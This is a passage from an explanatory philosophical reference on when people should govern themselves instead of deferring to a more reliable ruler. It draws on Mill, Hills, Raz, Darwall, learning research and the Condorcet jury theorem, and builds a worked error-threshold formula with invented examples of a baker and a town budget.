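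- In Lisbon, *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* used the random selection of members to measure the effect of two full days of discussion. Participants knew more about the issue and thought the government more responsive. They did not become more confident in their own political ability, or any better at recognising how hard collective decisions are.
- In Austria, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared members of an assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who had not been selected and with a sample of the population. Members learned a good deal about the distribution of wealth, but there was no measurable effect on efficacy or on wider civic engagement.

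The comparison with unselected volunteers matters because people who volunteer for assemblies may already be unusually engaged. *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy* (2024) reports gains in interest, efficacy and perceived knowledge at a Polish assembly, but warns that recruitment may have favoured people who were already active. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, which summarises nearly 70 studies to help people advocate for assemblies, says that they reliably increase participants' knowledge, skills and efficacy, though the claim about knowledge is better supported than the other two. Disslbacher and colleagues are more cautious, because most existing studies cannot separate the effect of taking part from the kind of person who takes part.

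Mill's argument also requires the effects of participation to last and to reach the whole people. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, finds it unclear whether they do either. Michels (2011), in *Innovations in Democratic Governance*, found that only participants benefit and that there are often few of them. If the town held an assembly of 100 residents every year, with nobody serving twice, it would take a century to include all 10,000 adults.

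These studies measure what a few days of extra participation do to people who can already vote. Mill compared a lifetime with some public responsibility to a lifetime with none, and the effect of that difference could be much larger. It is reasonable to believe that people learn about the questions they are asked to decide, but Mill's prediction that a well-governed people would decline within a few generations is still a guess.

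### Practice by permission

A perfect ruler would know all this and would leave people enough to do, even if they sometimes budgeted badly. Mill would struggle to object on principle, because in *On Liberty* he refuses to rely on any idea of right independent of utility. He has to argue that a ruler cannot produce the same character as self-government does by leaving people tasks.

Mill says that people under a despot who refrained from using all his power could never forget that they had their liberty "on sufferance", by his permission. This repeats the complaint about domination, but it may also be a claim about character, since people might take less care over decisions that someone else can cancel.

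Mill's views on farming suggest that a ruler's permission can be enough for people to develop their abilities. As Chiu and Taylor show, he thought no other system did as much for people's intelligence and prudence as one in which peasants own their land or hold it at a fixed rent. He contrasted these peasants with Irish tenants, whose rents were so high that they gained nothing by working harder or planning ahead. On this account, peasants learn because they can count on keeping the results of their work, and an absolute ruler could guarantee that as well as an elected government could. A perfect ruler always keeps its promises, so if it promises to leave the bakery alone, Marta has as much reason to learn bookkeeping as any other baker.

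Leaving the budget to the residents is harder. If the ruler promises to let every budget stand, however disastrous, it has given up ruling on that subject. If it keeps the power to step in before a disaster, such as a bridge collapse, the residents know that none of their mistakes will be very serious. They could still learn a lot, as learner drivers do beside an instructor who has a second brake. But learners pay attention partly because they will soon be driving alone, and someone who expected the instructor always to be there might never learn to watch the road properly.

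The ruler could avoid this by hiding its power to step in, so that the residents believed they were on their own. They would then practise self-government as seriously as any free people, but only because the ruler had deceived them about who governed the town.

Mill also argued that any education that makes people more than machines makes them want to control their own actions. The leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, he noted, had been pupils of the Jesuits. If a ruler educated the residents well, they would therefore ask to take over from it. This seems likely with most rulers, but the Jesuits' pupils rebelled against fallible teachers. People educated enough to judge a perfect ruler might decide to leave the bridge to it, as a doctor who needs an operation still goes to a surgeon.

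A ruler that deliberately held back could probably teach the residents to understand budgets, argue fairly and consider their neighbours' interests. It would be harder to teach them to take final responsibility, because that means acting while knowing that nobody will put things right if they fail. They may never need this ability under a perfect ruler, but Mill would still want them to have it, since he considered the active, self-reliant character "intrinsically the best" as well as the most useful. To let them acquire it without deceiving them, the ruler would have to give up its power to step in and become the town's adviser.

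## Learning from one's own mistakes

Mill's case against the good despot concerned people's character, but practice may also make people better at making decisions. Residents who vote to fund a pool and lose a bridge as a result may choose more carefully next time. A ruler that always gets the budget right deprives them of that lesson. How much this matters depends on what people learn from a mistake that they would not learn from being told the right choice.

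### What a mistake teaches

Suppose the residents chose to build a pool instead of repairing the bridge because an engineer had estimated that the bridge would last ten more years. They overlooked that the estimate assumed no heavy lorries. When the bridge fails in the fourth year, they discover their mistake and can look for similar assumptions in next year's report on the water mains. If the ruler had ordered them to repair the bridge, they would have a sound bridge but would still misread engineers' reports.

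Mistakes can also teach people what they want. Marta may take over the bakery because she expects to enjoy being her own boss, and discover after two winters that she misses having colleagues. A perfect ruler would have known this when she was nineteen, but she might not have understood it if told. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa, 2017) points out that people often know things they can't fully put into words. An art historian can recognise a shade of blue that no description exactly identifies. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim might have known how someone was wronging her and still have struggled to explain it.

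Marta could also learn about herself without making a mistake. If the ruler made her a nurse, she would learn a lot from nursing. But she would not learn what it is like to run the bakery, and she might wonder about it for the rest of her life.

### Being told what is right

A person can know the right answer without understanding why it is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether people should settle a moral question, such as whether to eat meat, by asking a friend and trusting the answer. Hardly anyone objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, but many people feel that they ought to make up their own minds about whether eating them is wrong. Hills's explanation is that a bare verdict does not give the hearer moral understanding, which she defines by six abilities. A resident who understands why the town ought to repair the bridge before building a pool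 can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why;
2. explain why in her own words;
3. work out from the reasons that the bridge should come first;
4. reach the right conclusion from the reasons in a similar case, such as a leaking school roof;
5. give the right reasons when she hears only the conclusion;
6. give the right reasons for the conclusion in the similar case too.

Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practicing, not by hearing it described. The abilities help a person judge new cases. She also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but the action has no moral worth. By this standard, people who simply obeyed a perfect ruler would always act rightly but would get little moral credit.

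Hills thinks only some people should develop their moral understanding by using it, while others do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Similarly, a temperate person drinks one glass of wine and stops, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and so should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist.

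Sliwa thinks understanding is just having enough knowledge. In an example from Hills, Mary has studied farming and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, but can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers treat better. Hills thinks Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Sliwa thinks that Eleanor just knows less than Mary, who can picture the crowded stalls and the journey to slaughter, and that several weeks of conversation could make up the difference.

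Another of Sliwa's examples is Samir, who has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend. He sees reasons to say so and reasons to keep quiet, but he can't decide which are stronger. Someone whose judgment he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty are stronger, and he then understands why he should speak. This is a convincing case of understanding that comes partly from testimony. But Samir could use the answer because he already knew so much about friendship, and he presumably learned most of that from having friends.

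If Sliwa is right, a perfect ruler that patiently explained its decisions could give the residents understanding without letting any bridges collapse. Even if Hills is right that they would need practice at moral reasoning, the ruler could set them exercises, and practice doesn't require getting things wrong. The value of understanding is therefore a good reason to object to a ruler that only issues commands, but a much weaker one if the ruler also teaches.

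People who are still learning to make moral judgments may act wrongly in the meantime. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people ought, other things being equal, to minimise this risk, and that doing so sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Robert Howell accepts in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh the value of working out the answer for oneself, but insists that this value remains. Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad.

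Enoch's argument is very strong when the adviser is never wrong and the decision affects other people. Suppose a landlady has to decide whether it is fair to evict a tenant. If she ignores the perfect ruler's advice in order to improve her own moral understanding, and wrongly evicts him, he loses his home for the sake of her learning.

### Evidence from laboratories and classrooms

Early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner thought that making errors would entrench them. According to Metcalfe and colleagues (2024), experiments have largely found the opposite. People usually remember a correct answer better if they first gave a wrong one, as long as they receive the correct answer afterwards. *Learning from Errors*, Janet Metcalfe's 2017 review, adds that people correct an error more readily if they were confident in their wrong answer. She stresses feedback that examines the reasoning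 behind the mistake and suggests letting students make errors when little is at stake so that they perform well when the stakes are high.

Education researchers have studied a similar question in classrooms. A teacher can explain a new concept and then set problems on it, or set the problems first, before the students know how to solve them. A meta-analysis pooled 166 comparisons of the two orders from 53 studies. Students who started with the problems did better by 0.36 standard deviations at understanding concepts and applying them to new problems (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The average student in this group did better than about 64% of those who heard the explanation first. The order made practically no difference to how well students carried out standard procedures (−0.03).

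The benefit was larger, between 0.37 and 0.58, when teachers closely followed a design called productive failure. Students first invent several solutions of their own, usually without success, and the teacher then builds the lesson on their attempts. The researchers also calculated an overall figure of 0.87 with a method that uses only statistically significant results, but the figure of 0.36 is safer because it uses all the comparisons.

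Trying first did not help everyone. Children in grades two to five did slightly better with the explanation first, perhaps because they knew too little to produce useful wrong answers. Explanation first also worked better for general skills, such as changing one variable at a time in an experiment, possibly because students could not tell from the problems that their attempts had failed. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics or physics, where a teacher can show that an answer is wrong, which is often harder in politics.

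In these classroom studies, both groups eventually heard the correct explanation from a teacher. So the results support letting people try a problem before someone tells them the answer, but they don't show that people learn well when nobody can tell them. They suggest that the residents might learn best from a perfect adviser that let them draft a budget and then went through their mistakes with them.

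Ordinary politics usually gives worse feedback than this. If the bridge stands for another ten years, the residents won't know whether they were wise or lucky. If shops close after a tax rise, they can't tell how many would have closed without it. Marta may learn even less, because if the bakery fails she still won't know how she would have done as a nurse.

### When learning pays for itself

Learning from mistakes is worthwhile as an investment if people avoid more errors later than the extra ones they make at first. Suppose the residents make 100 equally important decisions a year. They get 30% wrong in the first year, and their error rate then falls by three percentage points a year until it levels off at 10%. A ruler could make the same decisions with a constant error rate of 15%.

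| Year | Residents' errors that year | Residents' total | Total for a 15% ruler | Total for a 5% ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 120 | 75 | 25 |
| 8 | 10 | 157 | 120 | 40 |
| 15 | 10 | 227 | 225 | 75 |
| 16 | 10 | 237 | 240 | 80 |
| 30 | 10 | 377 | 450 | 150 |

The residents make errors no more often than the 15% ruler by year 6, and less often from year 7. But by then they have made 45 more errors than the ruler would have, and their total doesn't fall below the ruler's until year 16.

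In their first seven years, the residents make 77 more errors than they would have made if their error rate had been 10% from the start, which is 10 errors a year. From year 8 on, their total after *n* years is 77 + 10*n*, while a ruler with an error rate of *e* percent has a total of *en*. The residents have made fewer errors in total once *n* is greater than 77 / (*e* − 10). This takes 15.4 years against the 15% ruler and 77 years against an 11% ruler, by which time nearly all of the original adults would be dead.

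If the ruler's error rate is 10% or lower, the residents never catch up. They fall behind a ruler with a 5% rate by another five errors every year, and after sixty years they have made 377 more errors than that ruler. They have made 677 more than a perfect ruler, who makes none.

The numbers are invented, but the result for the perfect ruler holds for any others. Even if residents eventually learned to stop making mistakes, they could never make up for their early ones, so their decisions overall would still be worse than those of a permanent perfect ruler.

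### Other reasons to learn

Someone who still wants the residents to learn by deciding could plausibly argue that competence is good in itself. People still study chess even though computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, and Marta might reasonably be proud of keeping her own books when a perfect accountant was available. But losing at chess harms nobody, and the residents could become competent at many other things, such as gardening or running a choir, without risking a bridge. The argument is therefore stronger for decisions about one's own life than for the budget, where competence would have to be valuable enough to justify 677 wrong decisions.

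A different argument is that people can't delegate some choices, and need practice to make them well. A ruler could write the perfect words for Marta to say to a grieving friend, but if she just read them out, she would hardly be consoling him. The residents also can't let the ruler decide whether they should keep the ruler, or their December vote would mean nothing. If people get better at such choices by practicing on ones they could delegate, they have a reason to keep making some of those themselves.

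The strength of this reason depends on whether skill in one kind of decision carries over to another. In the classroom studies, students applied what they had learned to new problems in the same subject, but trying first did not help them learn general skills. Residents who have written budgets will probably be better at judging a ruler's, but the experience is much less likely to help Marta console her friend. The argument supports practising on decisions that resemble the ones people can't delegate, but not keeping every decision.

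Learning could also protect residents if the ruler fails. This protection has no value if the ruler is certain to stay perfect, but it could matter a lot with a real ruler, just as people who rely on AI may have reason to keep up their own skills. Suppose a ruler with a 5% error rate fails after twenty years. Residents with no practice would start with a 30% error rate and make 77 more errors than practised residents would. But getting that practice by making all the decisions themselves for those twenty years would have led to 177 extra errors, so it would have done more harm than good if all errors are equally bad.

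Preparing for a breakdown is a good reason for the residents to stay in practice, but not for them to decide everything. They could prepare with fewer extra errors by keeping only ten decisions a year. If they learned as much from those ten as from a hundred, which is a generous assumption, the practice would lead to about 18 extra errors over twenty years. It would be worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown was more than about 23%. A smaller chance would be enough if errors did more harm after a breakdown, for example because nobody else knew how to run the water supply.

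### Societies as learners

A society can also correct its mistakes by replacing laws and officials that turn out badly, even if most individual citizens learn little. Tocqueville thought this was how American democracy prospered. He believed that aristocracies were far better at making laws, and that American officials were often less able and less honest than the men an aristocracy would have chosen. But he argued that the majority could not have an interest opposed to its own good, and that a bad official held power only briefly. He called the ability to have "repairable mistakes" the great privilege of the Americans, in the translation quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Repairable Mistakes*.

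Tocqueville was comparing democracy with aristocracy, which he considered more skilful but less devoted to the general good. His argument does not apply to a perfect ruler, because such a ruler would have the skill of the best aristocracy, aim at everyone's good, and make no mistakes that needed repair.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper complained that Plato had confused political philosophy by asking who should rule. Popper thought it was better to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He valued democracy most for letting people remove their government without bloodshed. By this standard, voters don't have to be good at choosing rulers, as long as they can tell when one has governed badly. Popper also argued that even a benevolent dictator would find it hard to learn whether his policies were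 working, because people under authoritarian rule are reluctant to complain.

These are good reasons to be able to remove any ruler that might be bad, but a perfect ruler would know how its policies were working without hearing complaints. People can also remove a ruler without learning from their mistake. If the town dismisses its manager after every disaster but never asks why it hired that person, it may hire the next one for the same bad reasons.

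Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) says more about how a democracy learns. She compares three explanations of how it might reach good decisions:

- The Condorcet jury theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.
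- The "diversity trumps ability" theorem says that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones.
- The American philosopher John Dewey treated policies as experiments. Citizens discuss a problem and try a solution, and those it affects report how well it works.

Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it best explains why democracies need people with different experiences, discussion as well as voting, and feedback through regular elections and protests. Her case study is community forestry in South Asia, where local groups managed forests less well because they excluded women. Women gathered much of the firewood, so they knew things about the forest that the men making the rules did not.

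A perfect ruler would already know what the women knew, so it would not need their votes to manage the forest well. But some readers of Dewey think he denied that a correct answer exists before people look for it. On their reading, a policy succeeds if the people who live with it are satisfied when they reflect on the results. That would make it hard for any ruler to be right in advance. The ruler might still be able to predict what would satisfy the residents, unless their satisfaction depended on having found the solution themselves. Saying that it does is close to claiming that authorship adds value.

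### When mistakes are too costly

Tocqueville limited his argument to communities that can survive their bad laws long enough to correct them, and some mistakes leave no time for correction. If the bridge collapses under a school bus, other people may learn from it, but the children who died cannot benefit. A town can also destroy its ability to correct later mistakes, for instance by abolishing elections. Popper recommended small, gradual reforms because their mistakes are easier to discover and undo. The residents could try a new bus timetable in one district first, but no such trial is possible for a bridge collapse. Even someone who values learning highly has a strong reason to let a perfect ruler, or at least a perfect adviser, prevent irreversible disasters.

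People also learn less from their mistakes when someone else suffers from them. American voters could correct the mistakes that hurt them, but enslaved people had no vote, and it took a civil war to end slavery. The majority's self-interest did nothing to protect people outside the majority. Letting people learn from their mistakes is easiest to defend when they bear the losses themselves, as Marta would if her bakery failed. The residents who voted for the bridge suffer from the pool supporters' mistake, though they didn't need the lesson.

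Societies also lose knowledge when one generation replaces another. Suppose that every fifteen years new people take over the residents' decisions and start again at a 30% error rate. Each group makes 227 errors in its fifteen years, compared with 225 for the ruler, who errs 15% of the time, so the town's total never falls below the ruler's, however long it governs itself. If each group stays for thirty years, it makes 73 fewer errors than the ruler over that time. Whether learning lets the town make fewer errors than the ruler therefore depends on how much one generation can pass on to the next.

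The town could write down what it learned, perhaps as a rule that engineers must allow for heavy lorries when they inspect a bridge. This would prevent the same mistake. But residents who follow the rule forty years later are relying on testimony, much as they would if the ruler had given it to them. Their bridges will be safe, but unless someone explains the reason for the rule, they may not think to check the assumptions in a report on the water mains.

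## How reliable a ruler must be before handing over is justified

Real rulers, advisers and machines all make mistakes, so anyone who might rely on one has to decide how many mistakes are too many. The simplest answer is that people should hand a decision to whoever makes fewer mistakes than they do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version of it, with an exception for decisions that people have good reason to make themselves.

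### Raz's two conditions

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His theory is called the service conception, because it holds that an authority has to serve the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. It has two main conditions:

- **The normal justification thesis.** People would conform better to the reasons they already have by following the authority than by acting on their own judgment.
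- **The independence condition.** On the matter in question, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

Raz thinks an authority should base its directives on reasons people already have, such as Marta's reason to save for her old age and the residents' reason to keep the bridge standing. He compares this to an arbitrator, who bases a ruling on the merits of a dispute. The parties are then supposed to let the ruling replace their own assessment of the merits, rather than weigh it against other considerations.

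*Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) quotes Raz's example of a financial expert who makes the right decision about selling shares in 20% more cases than the investor does. Suppose the investor, Marta, makes the right choice in 60% of yes-or-no decisions and the expert in 80%, and that their errors are independent. If she always follows the expert, she will be right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the expert is right in about 73% of cases. If she overrules the expert in a quarter of their disagreements, with no idea in which ones the expert is wrong, she will be right only 75% of the time.

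Raz's conditions apply separately to each person and subject. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) discusses his example of a pharmacologist who has no reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on other subjects. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) describes a hypothetical yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The independence condition is easy to meet for members who don't care about the toys, but it might not be met for a member who regarded the decision as an important exercise of her autonomy.

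A perfect ruler always knows better than its subjects, so on Raz's theory the independence condition is nearly the only ground for keeping any decision from it. Marta could plausibly invoke that condition to keep her choice of career. The town would find it harder to show that writing its own budget matters more than getting the budget right. Raz supports democracy, but according to Rondel he bases its legitimacy on its ability to make sound decisions, and a perfect ruler would make sounder ones.

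### Whether an expert may give orders

Stephen Darwall denies that reliability can give anyone a right to obedience. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), he describes two ways to get a man to take his foot off yours. You can show him that you are in pain, so that he wants it to stop, or you can demand that he move because he has no right to step on you. If he accepts that you may demand this, he also accepts that you may complain if he refuses. Darwall thinks authority always involves this kind of accountability between people. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that expecting to comply better with your own reasons by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason to accept their authority.

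Darwall's main counterexample, which McBride (2011) quotes at length in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, also involves a financial expert. Darwall supposes that he would provide better for his retirement if he did whatever the expert told him. It would make sense to do so, but she would have no right to his obedience.

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agrees that this expert has no authority over Darwall, but gives a different explanation. Once she tells him which pension fund to choose and he believes her, he knows what to do as well as she does, so she no longer meets the normal justification thesis. McBride generalizes that an instruction can remove the knowledge gap that made it worth following. Raz gives a different account of instructions that coordinate people. Nobody can find out which side of the road to drive on by studying the merits of left and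 right, so a legislator who picks a side does more than report an expert opinion.

This reply seems to weaken the perfect ruler's claim to command. If the residents believe the ruler that the bridge needs repair before winter, they know as well as the ruler does what they should do about it. The ruler's knowledge makes it an excellent adviser, but it has no authority over them on that point. It could still have authority to set the date of the roadworks, because people need to agree on a date even if several would do equally well.

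In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) defend a stronger role for experts. They suspect that people doubt an expert's authority in personal matters because hardly anyone knows what is best for another adult. They think a teacher would have real authority over her student if she knew exactly what was best for him and he had good reason to believe that she did. But they add that she would often know that he ought to make his own mistakes, and could direct him to do so. A perfect ruler might give Marta the same instruction about her career.

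*Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma, 2007) argues that people can often benefit from an expert's judgment by giving it great weight, without giving up their own. Many cancer patients, for example, compare their doctor's advice with the latest research. They may follow the doctor in most cases of conflict, but they still make the decision. This works only for people who can tell when an expert is likely to be wrong. Himma makes an exception for an authority that people know to be infallible and sincere, because they could gain nothing by second-guessing it. A perfect ruler falls under this exception, but only if the residents know it is perfect.

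Himma also denies that infallibility creates a duty to obey. Like Estlund, he holds that being right does not in itself give someone authority, but he applies the point even to traffic rules. A driver on the wrong side of the road does wrong because she endangers people who are following the rule, no matter who issued it.

Darwall and Himma give good reasons to doubt that a reliable ruler has the right to force people to obey. But Marta may be wise to follow an expert who has no right to command her, and she can ask how reliable the expert would have to be to justify that.

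### A formula for the threshold

Raz's conditions don't say how to weigh a more accurate decision against the value of making it oneself. The simple model below, which is this reference's own illustration, puts both on one scale. It uses seven quantities:

- *p* is the person's own error rate.
- *q* is the ruler's error rate.
- *L* is the loss from an error.
- *A* is the value of being the author of the decision.
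- *V* is the value of what the person learns by deciding.
- *C* is the cost in time and effort of deciding.
- *R* is the expected cost of the ruler failing beyond repair.

Deciding for oneself has an average cost of *pL* + *C* − *A* − *V*, and handing over has an average cost of *qL* + *R*. Handing over is better if it costs less, which is the case when

*q* < *p* − (*A* + *V* + *R* − *C*) / *L*.

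The right-hand side is the error threshold. If *A*, *V*, *R* and *C* are all zero, the formula reduces to the rule of relying on anyone who makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose Marta has taken over the bakery and gets 20% of her business decisions wrong, so *p* is 0.2. The table gives her threshold for several decisions, using invented amounts.

| Decision | *L* | *A* + *V* − *C* | *R* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
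| Choosing a flour supplier | £100 | £5 | £0 | 0.15 |
| Arranging the shop window | £20 | £5 | £0 | −0.05 |
| Choosing a supplier, with a ruler she may be unable to remove | £100 | £5 | £10 | 0.05 |
| Filling in a tax form | £100 | −£5 | £0 | 0.25 |

A shopkeeper should let the ruler choose her supplier if it errs less than 15% of the time. It has to be clearly better at this than she is, because she values making the choice herself. She should refuse to let even a perfect ruler arrange her shop window, because her own mistakes with it cost her £4 on average and arranging it is worth £5 to her. She hates filling in tax forms, so she should hand them over even to a ruler that makes slightly more mistakes than she does.

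When *A* + *V* − *C* is £5, a perfect ruler is worth using only for decisions in which an error would cost more than £25. If Marta's error rate fell to 5%, this threshold would rise to £100. People who make fewer errors can therefore reasonably keep decisions with higher stakes.

The £10 for *R* could represent a 1% chance of a failure that costs £1,000. Including this £10 lowers the highest acceptable error rate for choosing a supplier from 15% to 5%, so a ruler that errs 10% of the time is good enough only if Marta can dismiss it. For a perfect ruler, *R* is zero by definition.

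*A* is the hardest quantity to measure, although experimenters have tried to estimate something like it by measuring control premiums, the expected payoff that people give up to keep control of a decision. Placani raises the deeper problem that people may have no common scale for comparing the value of deciding correctly with the value of deciding for themselves. But a rough range for *A* can be enough. Suppose *V* and *C* cancel out, *R* is zero, and Marta can only say that choosing her supplier is worth between £2 and £10 to her. Her threshold is then between 10% and 18%. She should accept a ruler that errs less than 10% of the time and refuse one that errs more than 18% of the time, and she would be uncertain only about rulers in between.

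### Larger stakes and other people's losses

If *A* is fixed, the threshold gets closer to *p* as the stakes grow. If an error costs £10,000, Marta's threshold is 19.95%, so almost any improvement in accuracy justifies handing over. Some arguments for letting AI govern rely on astronomical stakes in this way. But *R* may grow with the stakes too, since a ruler in charge of more important decisions can do more damage if it fails.

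Authorship may also matter more when more is at stake. Choosing a career matters more to Marta than arranging a window, partly because a bad career would cost her more. Suppose authorship is worth a fixed share of the possible loss, so that *A* = *aL*. The threshold becomes

*p* − *a* − (*V* + *R* − *C*) / *L*.

If the other terms cancel out and *a* is 0.05, the threshold is 15% whatever the stakes. If *a* is 0.25, the threshold is −5%, and Marta should refuse even a perfect ruler for large decisions as well as small ones. Anyone defending self-government on important matters therefore has to show that *a* is greater than people's own error rate.

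This is more plausible for Marta's career than for where a surgeon should cut. Decisions with the same stakes can therefore need different values of *a*.

The formula also implies that people who decide badly have less reason to keep making their own decisions. If *a* is 0.25, Marta should refuse a perfect ruler if her own error rate is 20%, but not if it is 30%. Many people would say she has the same right to choose her career in both cases.

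One way to avoid this result is to give authorship absolute priority over accuracy. This is hard to believe as a claim about value, because it would mean that Marta should never let an accountant decide anything for her, however dull the decision and however bad she is at accounts. It is more plausible as a claim about rights, since a patient with the right to refuse an operation may still leave the decision to the doctor. The formula can then help Marta judge when it is wise to hand over a decision, but it doesn't entitle anyone to take the decision from her.

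The calculation changes again when other people suffer from the errors. If the landlady's interests can't outweigh her tenant's when she decides whether to evict him, *A* drops out of the formula. *C* drops out too, because saving herself trouble doesn't justify a greater risk to him, and so does *V* if only she benefits from what she learns. This leaves

*q* < *p* − *R* / *L*,

where *R* now includes only costs to the tenant. If *R* is zero, she should defer to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than she does.

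Town budgets are a mixed case, because most of the people who suffer from a bad budget also had a say in it. Suppose a bad budget costs each of the town's 10,000 adults £100, and joint authorship is worth £5 to everyone who shares in it. Suppose also that the town gets 20% of its budgets wrong and the other terms cancel out. If all the adults count as joint authors, the ruler's error rate must be below 15% to justify handing over. If only the 6,000 who voted for the budget count, the average value of authorship falls to £3 and the threshold rises to 17%. Including children, who suffer from bad budgets but can't vote, would raise it a little further.

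### Finding the better decider

People rarely know either of the two error rates the formula requires. Raz says an authority's subjects must be able to know that it is legitimate, since they can't reliably benefit from an authority they can't identify. Kirby points out that this conflicts with other passages in which Raz says governments have authority even over Nazis and religious extremists who reject it.

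Kirby argues that Raz must choose whether an authority's legitimacy depends on its subjects reliably believing that it is legitimate. If it does, subjects still act on their own judgment when they obey, but a good government has no authority over people who are deeply mistaken about what is good. If it doesn't, the government keeps its authority over those people, but their obedience need not be an exercise of their own judgment. A perfect ruler that nobody could recognise would have authority only if Raz gave up the requirement.

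It is unwise to follow an expert you have no reason to trust. Star and Delmas imagine a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and tells you to do something that could change your life. They compare him with a coach you hired to do the same. Both may be equally reliable, but you have grounds for trusting only the coach.

A short record of past decisions is weak evidence of a ruler's reliability. A ruler with a true error rate of 15% will usually make between 8 and 22 errors in 100 decisions, so the residents could easily mistake it for one that errs 20% of the time. After 1,000 decisions, its observed error rate will usually be between about 13% and 17%. Even a long record is a poor guide to the next decision if the earlier ones were easier.

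The residents also need a way to tell which decisions were wrong. If they compare the ruler's answers with their own, and they get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a perfect ruler will seem wrong 20% of the time, while one that shares all their prejudices will seem perfect. Judging a ruler by agreement therefore rewards flattery. The residents can test it more safely on questions whose answers later become clear, such as how much a repair will cost, or on old decisions whose results it hasn't seen. They could then hand over minor decisions that they can take back, though success with those would be weak evidence about decisions of a different kind.

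Even a reliable ruler may make mistakes that an ordinary person can spot. In one of Quigley's examples, a government has reasonably restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a district boundary, and isn't receiving proper care. The woman is no expert on epidemics, but she knows something about her own case that the people who drew the boundary did not. Quigley concludes that people can't list in advance all the subjects on which they should defer, and proposes instead that they make a habit of obeying the law and interrupt that habit when something seems badly wrong.

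Whether such interruptions help depends on how good people are at spotting errors. Suppose a ruler gets 5 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and Marta overrules it in 6 cases. If she is right in 4 of them, the total falls to 3 errors, 1 that she missed and 2 that she caused. If she is right in only 2, the total rises to 7, and if the ruler had been perfect, all 6 of her interruptions would have been mistakes.

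### Many voters

A group's error rate can be much lower than its members'. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, a majority's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right.

If three residents are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time and wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one resident. With five residents the majority's error rate is 5.8%, and with eleven it is 1.2%.

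For a group, *p* in the threshold formula is the majority's error rate. If *A* + *V* − *C* is still £5 for each resident, *L* is £100 and *R* is zero, a group of five should accept only a ruler that errs less than 0.8% of the time. A group of eleven should refuse even a perfect ruler, because the group's own mistakes cost less than the value of deciding. Under the theorem's assumptions, a town of 10,000 would almost never be wrong, so it would gain very little from any ruler.

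Real towns are wrong much more often than this, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Rondel doubts that voters are generally more likely to be right than wrong. He quotes Estlund's remark that people could easily do worse than a coin flip, for example if they were systematically racist or sexist and the question involved race or sex. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the theorem works in reverse, so a majority of three is right about 43% of the time and larger groups do even worse.

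Voters' errors are also often correlated, meaning people tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose all the residents rely on the same engineer's report for 30% of questions, which is right 80% of the time, and judge the rest independently. Each resident is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is wrong much more often than the theorem predicts.

| Voters | Majority's error rate if errors are independent | Majority's error rate if voters share a source on 30% of questions |
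|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 6.0% |

When the report is wrong, everyone is wrong, so adding voters cannot bring the error rate below 6%. The town's threshold at that rate is 1%, using the same values as before. If the residents relied on the same report for every question, their error rate would be 20% and the threshold would be 15%. Correlated errors therefore strengthen the case for a ruler by raising the threshold.

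The same reasoning applies to a ruling council. Eleven identical machines would make the same mistakes and so would be no more reliable than one. Discussion can make voters more or less reliable, since it spreads useful information but can also spread mistakes. This is another reason to include people with different experiences, as Anderson recommends.

### One ruler's errors reach everyone

A vote combines many judgments into one decision, but people can also decide separately. The formula assumes that an error does the same harm whoever makes it, which may be false if a single ruler replaces many people who decide separately.

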